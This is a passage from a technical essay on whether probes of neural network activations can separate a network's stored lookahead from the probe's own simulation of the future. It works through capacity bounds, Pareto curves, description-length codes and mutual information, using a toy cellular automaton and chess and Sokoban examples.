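Combining these and solving for *a* gives the bound. Zhang and colleagues conclude from it that if a small probe reaches high accuracy on many examples, the labels cannot have been random with respect to the model, so the model must already contain significant information about them.

Limiting the probe's capacity does not solve the problem on the ring. A probe with two hidden units that predicts one cell has 40 input weights, two output weights and three offsets, or 45 parameters. At 32 bits each, P is 1,440 bits. With 100,000 examples, P/N is 0.0144, and the ceiling on accuracy for random labels is about 57%. Yet the same probe can predict the ring's real future with 100% accuracy, even though the network it reads from only copies its input.

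The theorem is correct, but its assumption about the labels fails because the labels follow a short rule. There are 190 ways to choose two of the twenty cells, so specifying one pair takes log₂ 190, or about 7.6 bits. Predicting seven steps ahead requires specifying eight cells, which takes about 17 bits. A probe with 1,440 bits has far more capacity than either requires.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations and the labels are related. For lookahead, we already knew this, because the activations encode the present state, which determines the future.

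A larger N also reduces how much the probe can gain by memorising, but gives it more examples from which to learn the rule. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that the original V-probes trained on 25 or 50% as many tokens as the model itself. The paper therefore introduces a second version that needed only 0.25% as many, but this version had a rank-32 adapter and could slightly adjust the model's attention layers.

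The bound is also weak for the probes it was meant to defend. Zhang and colleagues don't give P a value. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 3,584 numbers in each activation, so a classifier with two answers has 7,168 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the classifier has 114,688 bits for the 20,000 training examples of their logic puzzles, which puts the ceiling above 100%. Real networks store far less per weight. Zhong and Andreas measured 0.41 bits per trainable parameter in their partly frozen transformers. At that rate, the ceiling for the classifier without its adapter would be about 73%.

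The experiments give firmer support than the proof does. On most tasks, V-probing a randomly initialised model did only slightly better than guessing. The exception was a task about chains of syllogisms, with four possible answers. On its two easier versions, the random model reached 55% and 57%, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for the pretrained model.

### Can a shallow probe follow many steps?

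A better defence of small probes is that they can carry out only a few steps in sequence. Each move in a game depends on the one before it, and a probe with one hidden layer has very little depth for working through a series of moves.

There are theorems that support the idea. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, studies a system whose state is a single number x between 0 and 1. At each step, the state becomes

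f(x) = 2x if x ≤ 1/2, and 2(1 − x) otherwise

The function f stretches the line from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it in half. Each step doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so the state after k steps, plotted against the starting state, is a zigzag with 2ᵏ pieces. A deep network can apply f once every two layers, with two units in each layer. Widening a single layer adds only one piece per unit.

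Telgarsky takes 2ᵏ evenly spaced starting points, for which the state after k steps alternates between 0 and 1, and proves that any function with t straight pieces gets at least this share of them wrong:

(2ᵏ − 4t) / (3 · 2ᵏ)

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has at most 1,001 pieces, so it must get at least 29% of the points wrong at 15 steps ahead. If such a probe predicted that state with 90% accuracy from a network's activations, the network must have done part of the computation, because the probe could not have computed the answer from x. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) extends the result to a wide range of networks by showing that, for every k, networks with about k layers need exponentially many units to approximate some networks with about k³ layers.

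Such an argument depends on several conditions. The future must be hard to compute on the researcher's data. Telgarsky's points cover the whole zigzag, but if most of the data fell on a few of its pieces, a shallow probe would do well. There must also be no simple way to approximate the future. If a rule of thumb correctly predicts 92% of a chess network's later moves, a probe with 92% accuracy may have learned only that rule.

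The future must also be hard to compute from the way the network encodes the present. In Telgarsky's system, each starting point x is a fraction i/2ᵏ, and the state after k steps is 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd, which is the last binary digit of x. If a network stored x as a list of binary digits instead of as one number, a linear probe could read the state k steps ahead from a single digit, even though the network stored only the present state.

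No known theorem establishes these conditions for chess or Sokoban, and many step-by-step processes have shortcuts. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that have a finite number of states and read one symbol per step. It proves that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any such machine with a number of layers proportional to log T. The transformer combines the steps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so a thousand steps take about ten rounds. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of steps. For example, two layers can track a position in a corridor with walls at both ends.

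Some machines, including one that can put five objects into every possible order, probably have no shortcut of fixed depth. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, and Liu and colleagues describe whether they are as a major open question. Their constructions would also be less efficient in an ordinary MLP than in a transformer. Standard training produced shortcuts in their experiments, but these often failed on sequences longer than those in training.

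Theorems about the total size of a computation help even less. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that until November 2026, every known lower bound on the size of general circuits for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the input length n. An OpenAI model then proved that checking a list for repeated items requires slightly larger circuits, by a factor of a power of log n. A bound this weak could not show that a probe with a few thousand weights is too small to predict chess moves.

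The arguments about depth are also weakest at the short horizons that researchers usually study. A probe with 1,000 hidden units can follow Telgarsky's zigzag exactly for nine steps, and the chess probes of Jenner and colleagues look for the third move of a line. The arguments don't apply to V-probing, because it uses the model's full depth. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* found that deeper layers did better on quantities further from the question, which suggests that the model works through the dependencies layer by layer. But the researchers add that a single layer might carry out several steps.

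### A linear probe as a lookup table

Limiting a probe to weighted sums does not guarantee that it only reads out answers. Suppose a network represents the ring's state with a one-hot code, a vector with one entry for each of the 1,048,576 states, in which the entry for the present state is 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying a matrix W by this vector picks out one column of W:

Wh(s) = the column of W for state s

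If the linear probe's column for state s contains the future of s, the probe is a lookup table for F and is always right, however many steps ahead the target lies. Limiting its rank hardly matters, because a probe with five possible answers has five rows, so its rank is at most five even if it covers a million states.

A full lookup table needs to see every state in training, and it would learn random labels just as easily, so a control task would expose it. Partial versions are harder to detect. For two cells a and b,

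a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab

If a network stores the product ab along with a and b, a linear probe can compute the exclusive-or of a and b exactly, including on new states, even though the product describes only the present. A network might compute many such combinations for other purposes, or because it is wide and has random weights.

The same effect appears in real data. When Pimentel and colleagues compared word representations using only the simplest linear probes, one-hot codes, which contain only the word's identity, appeared to encode more grammar than BERT, a large trained language model. Their explanation is that a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity, which a one-hot code provides in the most convenient form. They call the result nonsensical and respond by plotting accuracy against probe complexity instead of fixing one limit.

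### What tight limits miss

But a limited probe can miss a plan that is there, as linear methods missed the symbols in the networks of Csordás and colleagues. In a milder case, Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with two hidden layers identified 92.8% of the grammatical dependencies and the bilinear probe 91.0%, even after they adjusted each probe for selectivity. They conclude that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function, and that an MLP is sometimes the right choice.

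It would be convenient if reading out a nonlinear plan took less capacity than simulating one, so that a researcher could set the limit in between. On the ring, the two can take exactly the same capacity. Suppose a network really does compute a cell's value c four steps ahead, but stores it as

v = c ⊕ r

where r is an unrelated present cell that it also stores. A linear probe trained in the usual way finds no trace of c. A probe with two hidden units can recover it as v ⊕ r, which reads out the network's plan. With the same two units connected to different inputs, it can instead compute c from the present cells four places to the left and right, which ignores the plan. Any limit on hidden units, depth or parameters that allows the first probe also allows the second.

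## What does a curve of accuracy against complexity add?

No single limit on a probe's capacity separates reading out from simulating, so a researcher can train probes of many sizes and look at how accuracy rises with complexity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the dispute over how complex a probe should be as unresolved. Some researchers want the smallest possible probe, so that they can attribute its success to the network. Others want the most expressive one available, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the activations carry. A curve includes results for both kinds of probe, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them.

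### Pareto probing

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a problem with two goals, high accuracy and low complexity. They train many probes on the same activations and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. Badly trained probes don't appear on the frontier, because better probes of the same size take their place.

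To compare representations by a single score, they measure the area under the frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. Let A(c) be the highest accuracy of any probe with complexity c or less, and let C be the largest complexity considered. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

(1/C) ∫₀ᶜ A(c) dc

The hypervolume depends heavily on the choice of C. Suppose we train probes in the usual way on the ring's raw cells to predict four steps ahead. With no hidden units they are right half the time, with one they can be right three times out of four, and with two they can always be right. If C is 10 hidden units, the hypervolume for the raw cells is (0.5 + 0.75 + 8 × 1)/10 = 0.925, compared with 1 for a network that has already computed the answer. If C is 1,000 units, the scores are 0.999 and 1, almost the same. Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to show the curves alongside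 the score.

They measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. To compare linear probes with MLPs, they train a probe of the same design on shuffled labels and record how many it can fit. A design that memorises more labels counts as more complex. Unlike a control task, this test gives separate occurrences of a word different labels and measures accuracy on the training data.

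For lookahead, the number of shuffled labels a probe can fit is a poor measure of complexity, because a probe that has learned a short rule looks almost as simple as a linear one. With 100,000 examples on the ring, the bit-counting limit from the previous section allows a linear probe at most about 55% accuracy on random labels, and a probe with two hidden units at most about 57%. The two probes would be close together on the plot, but only the one with hidden units can compute an exclusive-or. The number of hidden units is a better axis because it limits what the probe can compute.

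### Easy targets flatten the curves

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues applied their method to English, Basque, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They compared BERT with three codes that ignore the rest of the sentence: one-hot codes, a random vector for each word, and fastText, which learns one fixed vector per word. For each combination of language, task and code, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs.

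Two of the tasks, naming a word's part of speech and naming the grammatical relation between two given words, were easy. Under the simplest probes, random and one-hot codes almost always beat BERT. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot codes gave higher accuracy than BERT at every nuclear norm.

Small MLP probes were already about as accurate as large ones. A dictionary that returned each word's most common label in the training data got 86% of the English parts of speech right, and a similar one got 68% of the relations right. This left little room for a better representation to improve accuracy.

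The researchers then tried a harder task, full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on. They used a small parser that could not process context by itself. The table gives the hypervolumes for English, with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity.

| Representation | Part of speech | Grammatical relation | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
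| fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One-hot | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

BERT's lead over fastText was 0.04 on parts of speech and 0.17 on full parsing. BERT also led on parsing in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but it scored lower than fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27).

A study of lookahead can run into the same problem. If most of the later moves in a set of chess positions are recaptures or other obvious replies, a small probe on the raw board will predict them well, and the curves for all the layers will lie close together. The researcher then needs positions where the obvious reply is wrong.

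### Plotting accuracy for future states

To apply this method to lookahead, a researcher would plot probe accuracy against the number of hidden units, with a separate plot for each horizon. A linear probe has zero hidden units. Each plot would have one curve for every layer of the trained network, one for the raw input, and one for an untrained network of the same design. The raw-input curve shows how complex a probe must be to compute the future from the input alone. The untrained-network curve shows how much of any improvement over the raw input comes from random mixing of the input.

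On the ring, we can work out where the curves should reach 100%. A probe given only the present state can predict one cell by using one ReLU unit for each cell it has to combine, which gives the first row of the table. The other two rows are for networks that do look ahead. Besides the present state, one stores the state one step ahead and the other stores the state four steps ahead.

| What the network stores | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
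|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Present state and state 1 step ahead | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Present state and state 4 steps ahead | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

These numbers of units are sufficient but not always necessary. Three units are enough for four cells if the probe's output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold.

At four steps, the accuracy of probes with two or more hidden units doesn't distinguish the three networks. The difference is clearest at zero hidden units, where a linear probe can decode the state only from the network that has computed it.

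At seven steps, the probe needs four units instead of eight for each of the two networks that look ahead. This result alone suggests that both networks have done part of the computing, but not which part. The other horizons show which part, because the number of units needed falls to zero at one step for the first network and at four steps for the second.

The best evidence for lookahead that the method can provide is a trained layer's curve that starts high at zero hidden units, where the probe is linear, while the curves for the raw input and the untrained network start near chance. Since a linear probe computes so little, the network must have done most of the computation. But the network may have computed quantities that help predict the future instead of the future itself, just as the product ab lets a linear probe compute an exclusive-or.

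If a trained layer's curve matches the raw-input curve, the layer gives the probe no measurable help. The simplest explanation for any accuracy is then that the probe simulates the future itself. The layer may still store a plan, because a probe can need as many units to decode a nonlinearly stored plan as to simulate the future from the input.

Sometimes a probe needs hidden units to reach high accuracy on a layer, but fewer than it needs on the raw input. The network may have completed some of the steps, or it may have completed all of them and stored the result in a nonlinear form. Comparing layers can help distinguish these cases. If the curves shift left from one layer to the next, the network is probably working the answer out gradually, as the Othello network did with the board.

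The raw-input curve also prevents a mistake about how far ahead the network plans. If accuracy fell at three steps and rose again at four, a researcher might conclude that the network plans exactly four steps ahead. But if the dip came from the ring's rule, the raw-input curve would have the same dip.

### Trained probes fall short of the theoretical curve

A probe with enough units to compute an answer may still fail to learn it. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove that N ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough to compute whether the number of 1s among N bits is odd. They also trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on every possible input, for up to 17 bits. The 10-unit network had enough units to solve the problem for 10 bits, but training did not find the solution. Networks with more units than the problem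 required did better.

The measured curve for seven steps on the ring would probably rise somewhere above eight units, at a point that depends on the training method, the number of examples and the number of attempts. This dependence on training can bias the comparison in the network's favour. For example, a network might discard twelve cells and keep the eight that matter for the seventh step. It has computed nothing about the future, but a probe trained on its activations no longer has to find the right cells, so training may succeed there even if it fails on the raw input. A researcher should therefore give the raw-input probes more data and more attempts before concluding that they can't do the task.

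Some recent studies contain parts of such a plot. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained linear probes to predict a vehicle's future behaviour at several horizons. Probes on both early and late layers did substantially better than a baseline on the raw input at 20, 30 and 40 steps, and accuracy declined as the horizon grew. These results cover only the left end of the curves, where the probes are simplest, so they don't show whether a raw-input probe with a few hidden units would have done as well.

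*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) varies the hidden width of its probes. They predict what fraction of a robot's task remains, using the activations of models that turn images and instructions into actions. The paper compares how well the probes do on true and shuffled labels, and takes a large gap at high capacity as a sign that the activations hold information about progress. On the ring, however, a probe with two hidden units would show the same gap for a network that only copies its input. Adding a curve for probes trained on the raw input would separate the two cases.

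A single large probe can be informative if it fails. *Internal Planning in Language Models* trained a separate two-layer MLP for each future position and notes that a linear probe is a special case of such an MLP. If training went well, linear probes therefore cannot be more accurate than the MLP. But the paper calls its probing results inconclusive about long-range planning, and testing one probe size per position cannot show how accuracy depends on probe complexity.

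### Description length: the trade-off in bits

Description length combines accuracy and complexity in one number. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label probability p, that label costs

−log₂ p

bits. A pure guess between two answers costs one bit, while a correct prediction made with 99% confidence costs about 0.015 bits. An accurate probe therefore shortens the message, but the receiver has to get the probe somehow, and that has a cost too.

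Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose two ways to count it. The variational code sends the probe explicitly. Sender and receiver first agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that have to be precise and wide for weights that can vary without harm. The length of the message is

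KL(β ‖ α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term measures how far β has moved from α, and is the cost of the probe. The second is the cost of the labels yᵢ given the activations hᵢ. A weight that can vary freely costs very little, and the version that Voita and Titov used removes hidden units that aren't worth their cost.

The result depends on the prior, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that a researcher can always choose one that makes some probes look simpler than they should. On the ring, a prior that favours weights of zero would make a two-cell rule look especially simple.

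The online code never sends the probe at all. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, starting from the same random weights, and use it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1)

Here θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. The code length includes no separate penalty for complexity, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, so it depends on the learning algorithm.

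A small calculation with invented learning speeds illustrates this. The labels are 1,000 values of one cell on the ring, four steps ahead. One network has stored that future value, and the other only copies its input.

| Labels sent | Examples already seen | Answer stored: bits per label | Answer stored: total bits | Input copied: bits per label | Input copied: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
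| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.02 | 12 |
| All | | | 120 | | 312 |

Without a probe, sending the labels would take 1,000 bits. A probe on either network makes the message much shorter, and both probes end up almost perfectly accurate. The copier's message is longer than the other network's because its probe needs more examples to find the rule.

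We can also estimate how many bits describe the probe alone. If both final probes need 0.01 bits per label, each could encode all 1,000 labels in 10 bits. Subtracting this from the totals leaves 110 bits for the first probe and 302 for the second. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that is learned quickly. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this quantity is an upper bound on one form of the trained model's description length, a claim previously supported only by a heuristic argument.

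These codes detect memorisation better than accuracy does. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test with real and random word labels, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels eight times, while description length was always shorter for the real ones. The variational code also cut the two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real labels, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

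The codes also distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones, first-layer accuracy at tagging parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Researchers still recommend and use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity, and counts a property as "more encoded" if a simpler probe can extract it. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses the online code and a control task to probe a time-series model for frequencies.

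### Surplus description length

The length of an online code depends on how many labels the researcher sends, and this can change which representation looks best. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found an example in ELMo. With 461 labelled words, its lowest layer gave the shortest code for parts of speech. With 474,838 words, the next layer's code was little more than half as long as the lowest layer's.

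They propose choosing a target loss ε in advance and counting only the bits spent above it. If L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples, the surplus description length is

Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

In the ring calculation above, with ε set at 0.1 bits, the surplus is 90 bits for the network that stored the answer and 260 bits for the copier. Sending another 9,000 labels would lengthen both online codes but leave the surpluses unchanged. If the data run out before the probe reaches the target, the method gives only a lower bound.

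Whitney and colleagues use a problem very similar to the ring to show why a target is needed. The label is the exclusive-or of certain bits in the input. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw input. With little data, a probe does better on the noisy copy, but with enough data, a probe on the raw input learns the rule and makes no mistakes.

For lookahead, this means description length can rank a copier above a network that predicts the future. Suppose a network stores only its own forecast of a cell, which is right 90% of the time. Encoding the labels takes at least 0.47 bits each on average, however many there are. For the copier, Whitney and colleagues point to Gaussian elimination, which treats each labelled state as an equation and solves for the relevant cells. On the ring this takes about 20 independent examples, so encoding all the copier's labels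 takes about 20 bits. The copier therefore has the shorter code after about 43 labels.

Surplus description length still requires a choice, but makes it explicit as a target loss, ε. At ε = 0.5 bits, the network with the forecast has a surplus of about zero and the copier has about 10 bits. At ε = 0.1, a probe on the copier reaches the target, but a probe on the forecasting network never does. Whitney and colleagues recommend setting ε by training a large model on the raw input. In this example, a test for lookahead that followed their recommendation would favour the copier.

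### A short description can take a long time to run

A more basic weakness of description length as a test for simulation is that the rules of a process can be very short. Naming the two cells that matter four steps ahead on the ring takes only 7.6 bits. An ideal learner using an online code would start with all 190 pairs of cells, predict each label by a vote among the pairs that still fit, and discard the pairs that were wrong. Its total code length would never exceed 7.6 bits, however many labels it sent.

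If the network has computed the answer and stored it as a twenty-first number, naming that number takes 4.4 bits. An ideal measure of description length would therefore penalise the simulating probe by only about three bits. Even the 17 bits needed to name the eight cells for a prediction seven steps ahead are negligible in a message of a thousand labels.

A probe trained by gradient descent may need a far longer code than this, because it may need many examples to find a rule that takes only a few bits to state. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a small ReLU network with modest weights can compute the exclusive-or of any chosen set of inputs, then examines how hard such functions are to learn. In practice, an online code could therefore show a large difference between the copier and the network that stored the answer, but the difference would measure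 how hard the rule is for that training method to find. Most of it would disappear if the probe were fitted by Gaussian elimination instead.

The gap between the length of a description and the computation it requires is even wider for processes without a shortcut. The ring belongs to a family of one-dimensional automata in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The family has 256 rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits, and specifying a number of steps up to 1,024 takes another 10. Given a fixed program that applies the rule, these 18 bits specify an exact forecast 1,024 steps ahead, but computing that forecast step by step on 20 cells takes 20,480 updates.

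Chess search is similar. A program with the rules and a search procedure is short, and making it search one move deeper only changes a number. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each extra move of depth multiplies the number of lines to examine by about 30. A measure that counts bits of description barely penalises a probe that contains such a program, but one that limits computation can rule it out.

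Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define description length with a time limit. Applied to a probe that predicts labels Y from activations H, it is the smallest value of

|P| + E[−log₂ P(Y | H)]

among programs P that finish within T steps, where |P| is the length of the program in bits. A short program that runs for too long doesn't count.

Their experiments with automata show how much the limit can matter. They trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models soon predicted it almost perfectly. Under rule 30, which is just as short, they made no progress. If a probe with a similar amount of computation predicted that state from a network's activations, that would be strong evidence that the network had done the computation.

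A third rule, rule 54, produced a mixture of order and disorder. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final state directly with models that wrote out the intermediate states first. With little computation, the direct models did better, probably by learning many separate regularities about how patterns move and collide, which made their descriptions longer. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the description length dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and now had enough computation to run it.

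These experiments did not involve probing, so applying their results to probes is an inference. One could compare probes on the raw input with probes on the activations under the same time limit. If computing the future takes a lot of computation, a fast probe on the raw input has to rely on a long list of regularities or make mistakes. An equally fast probe on the activations can be both short and accurate if they already contain the future state.

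An ordinary MLP probe uses each weight once per prediction, so limiting its hidden units and layers limits its computation as well as its size. The distinction between size and computation matters most for probes that reuse their weights. A recurrent probe could apply the ring's rule a thousand times with no more parameters than applying it once requires, and V-probing runs the entire language model. For these probes, the horizontal axis should show the number of operations instead of the number of trainable weights.

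Limiting a probe's running time does not stop it from computing the future itself when there is a shortcut. The probe that simulates four steps ahead on the ring is both short and fast, with two hidden units and no intermediate states, so only a comparison with a linear probe reveals the simulation. Nobody knows how much of a network's later play in chess can be computed by such shortcuts. A curve for probes trained on the raw input can show that those probes found no shortcuts, but not that none exist.

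## What does information theory say the activations contain?

The result of a probing experiment depends on the probe as well as on the activations. Mutual information does not depend on the probe, because it measures how many bits one variable gives about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. But such a reader can always work out the future from the present, so it learns no more about the future from the activations of a network that plans than from those of one that copies its input. Several newer measures therefore limit the reader's computing power.

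### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a variable Y before seeing any evidence:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely squares has 6 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation R and makes perfect use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

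I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Calculating H(Y | R) requires the true probability of each label given each activation, which nobody knows for a real network. A probe provides an estimate q of these probabilities. Its average loss in bits on new data is called the cross-entropy:

H_q(Y | R) = E[−log₂ q(y | r)] = H(Y | R) + KL

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra cost of the probe's errors in estimating the probabilities. It is never negative, so a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

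I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R)

Suppose a probe on the ring predicts a cell's future value with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.47 bits, so the activations must hold at least 0.53 bits about that cell. A probe that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time raises the bound to 0.92 bits. A linear probe that can only guess gives a bound of zero, which is true but uninformative.

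*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes from this bound that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. The paper argues that there is "no difference" between the two in terms of mutual information. A probe can learn to predict the labels from the activations only if the activations contain information about the labels.

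By the same reasoning, reading out a future state and simulating it are equivalent in terms of information, because both kinds of probe reduce our uncertainty about the future by the same number of bits.

### Why processing cannot add information

The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory. For any function f,

I(Y; f(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

Anyone who has R can compute f(R), but someone who has only f(R) may not be able to get back to R. A network's activations are a function of its input, so no layer can hold more information about the future than the input does. If the function h that produces the activations has an inverse, we can apply the inequality twice:

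I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; h(S)) ≥ I(Y; h⁻¹(h(S))) = I(Y; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves this for BERT, assuming that no two sentences give the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that this assumption almost always holds for language models that read from left to right. The 2020 paper concludes that, under its own definition, looking for syntax in a sentence's activations is "nonsensical", because we already know they contain exactly as much of it as the sentence.

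If the ring's starting state is random, every future cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The present state completely determines each future cell, so the input contains exactly 1 bit of information about it. So does every invertible layer, whether or not the network has computed that cell. Adding randomness to the ring wouldn't distinguish the planner from the copier. If each future cell had a 10% probability of flipping at random, the information would drop to 0.53 bits for both.

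Looking ahead can even reduce the total information. Each reachable state of the ring has four predecessors, so one step of the rule loses two of the state's 20 bits. The second step loses two more, and later steps lose none. A network that overwrote its input with the state four steps ahead would hold only 16 bits about the present, while the copier holds all 20 with less computation.

By this measure, a printed chess diagram contains as much information about the best move as an engine that has analysed the position for an hour. Finzi and colleagues describe a similar paradox about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays at a superhuman level and its weights take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues attribute the paradox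 to the theory's assumption that whoever reads the information has unlimited computing power.

### Control functions and gain

Even if the total is fixed, one could ask how much information the activations hold beyond some simpler baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* does this with control functions, which strip an activation R down to the baseline. In its experiments, the control function c recovers the word from its BERT activation and replaces it with a code that ignores the rest of the sentence. The gain is the information lost in doing so:

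G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label, such as a part of speech. The researchers estimated each conditional entropy by training 50 MLP probes and keeping the one that did best on validation data. The table shows results in bits for four of their eleven languages, with fastText as the baseline.

| Language | Part of speech: entropy | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain | Gain for grammatical relations |
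|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations, the largest gain was 12% of the entropy, in English.

The true gain can't be negative, because the fastText code is itself a function of the BERT activation. But the estimated gain is one probe's loss minus another's, and each loss includes that probe's errors. In Basque and Turkish, the probe on BERT had the larger errors. So these numbers partly measure how hard the information was to extract, which should not affect mutual information. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that the rest of the sentence gives about a word's part of speech once we know the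 word. That quantity depends only on the language and would be the same for every invertible representation.

For lookahead, the natural baseline is the present state S. The gain is then

I(F; h(S) | S) = 0

because the activation h(S) adds nothing for someone who already has S. This would still be true of a network that searched a hundred moves ahead. Sion makes the same point about language models: if a model is deterministic, its hidden states contain no knowledge that is absent from the input, so the question is how the model organises and uses what the input gives it.

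If a network has memory, its activations may contain information about its future moves that the current board lacks. Suppose two plans are equally good in a Sokoban position, and the agent has already begun one of them. Its memory may record which one, and so help predict its next moves. This information came from earlier boards and moves, so if the baseline includes them, the gain is again zero.

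### When lost information shows that a network computed something

Mutual information is more useful when an activation lacks part of the state. Suppose a network keeps a separate activation for each cell of the ring. At first, each activation holds only its own cell's current value, which gives 0 bits about that cell's value four steps ahead, because the future value is a ⊕ b. Here a and b are the current values of the cells four places to the left and right.

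Now suppose that at a later layer, this activation holds 1 bit about the future value. The network must have brought in information from a and b, but it may have just copied both and left them for the probe to combine. We can check by measuring how much information the activation holds about the pair (a, b). If the network copied both cells, the activation holds 2 bits about the pair. If it holds only 1 bit, that bit is a ⊕ b, and the network must have computed it, because the activation no longer holds a and b separately for a probe to combine.

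This is strong evidence, but the test requires real loss of information. Such loss is rare in transformers, since the activation at a language model's last position almost always identifies the entire prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that an activation at an earlier position depends only on the text up to that point. It lacks information about the later words of the prompt, but may still contain all the information about the text before them.

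Researchers can also discard information deliberately. *Internal Planning in Language Models* trained a compressor to replace a block of activations with one code from a limited list, and a second network to reconstruct the block from that code. It then counted how often each code from the activations before the output occurred with each code from the activations for later text, and used these counts to calculate the mutual information between them. When a task needed a longer horizon, the codes before the output shared information with tokens beyond the next one. In tasks that depended on local syntax, most of the shared information concerned tokens close to the next one.

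This method has an advantage over a probe because training rewards the compressor only for reconstructing activations, not for learning how the present leads to the future. If its code had room for just one bit, we could recover a future cell exactly if the network had computed that cell and the compressor had kept it, but we would learn nothing about any cell four steps ahead if the compressor had kept a present cell of the ring instead.

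The compressor keeps whatever helps most with reconstruction, and a plan may be only a small part of the activations. A summary of the present can also share information with the future without any lookahead, if some futures are more likely in some situations. The researchers don't treat the mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Its size depends on the number of codes and on what the compression discards, so they compare values only within the same experiment.

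### Usable information

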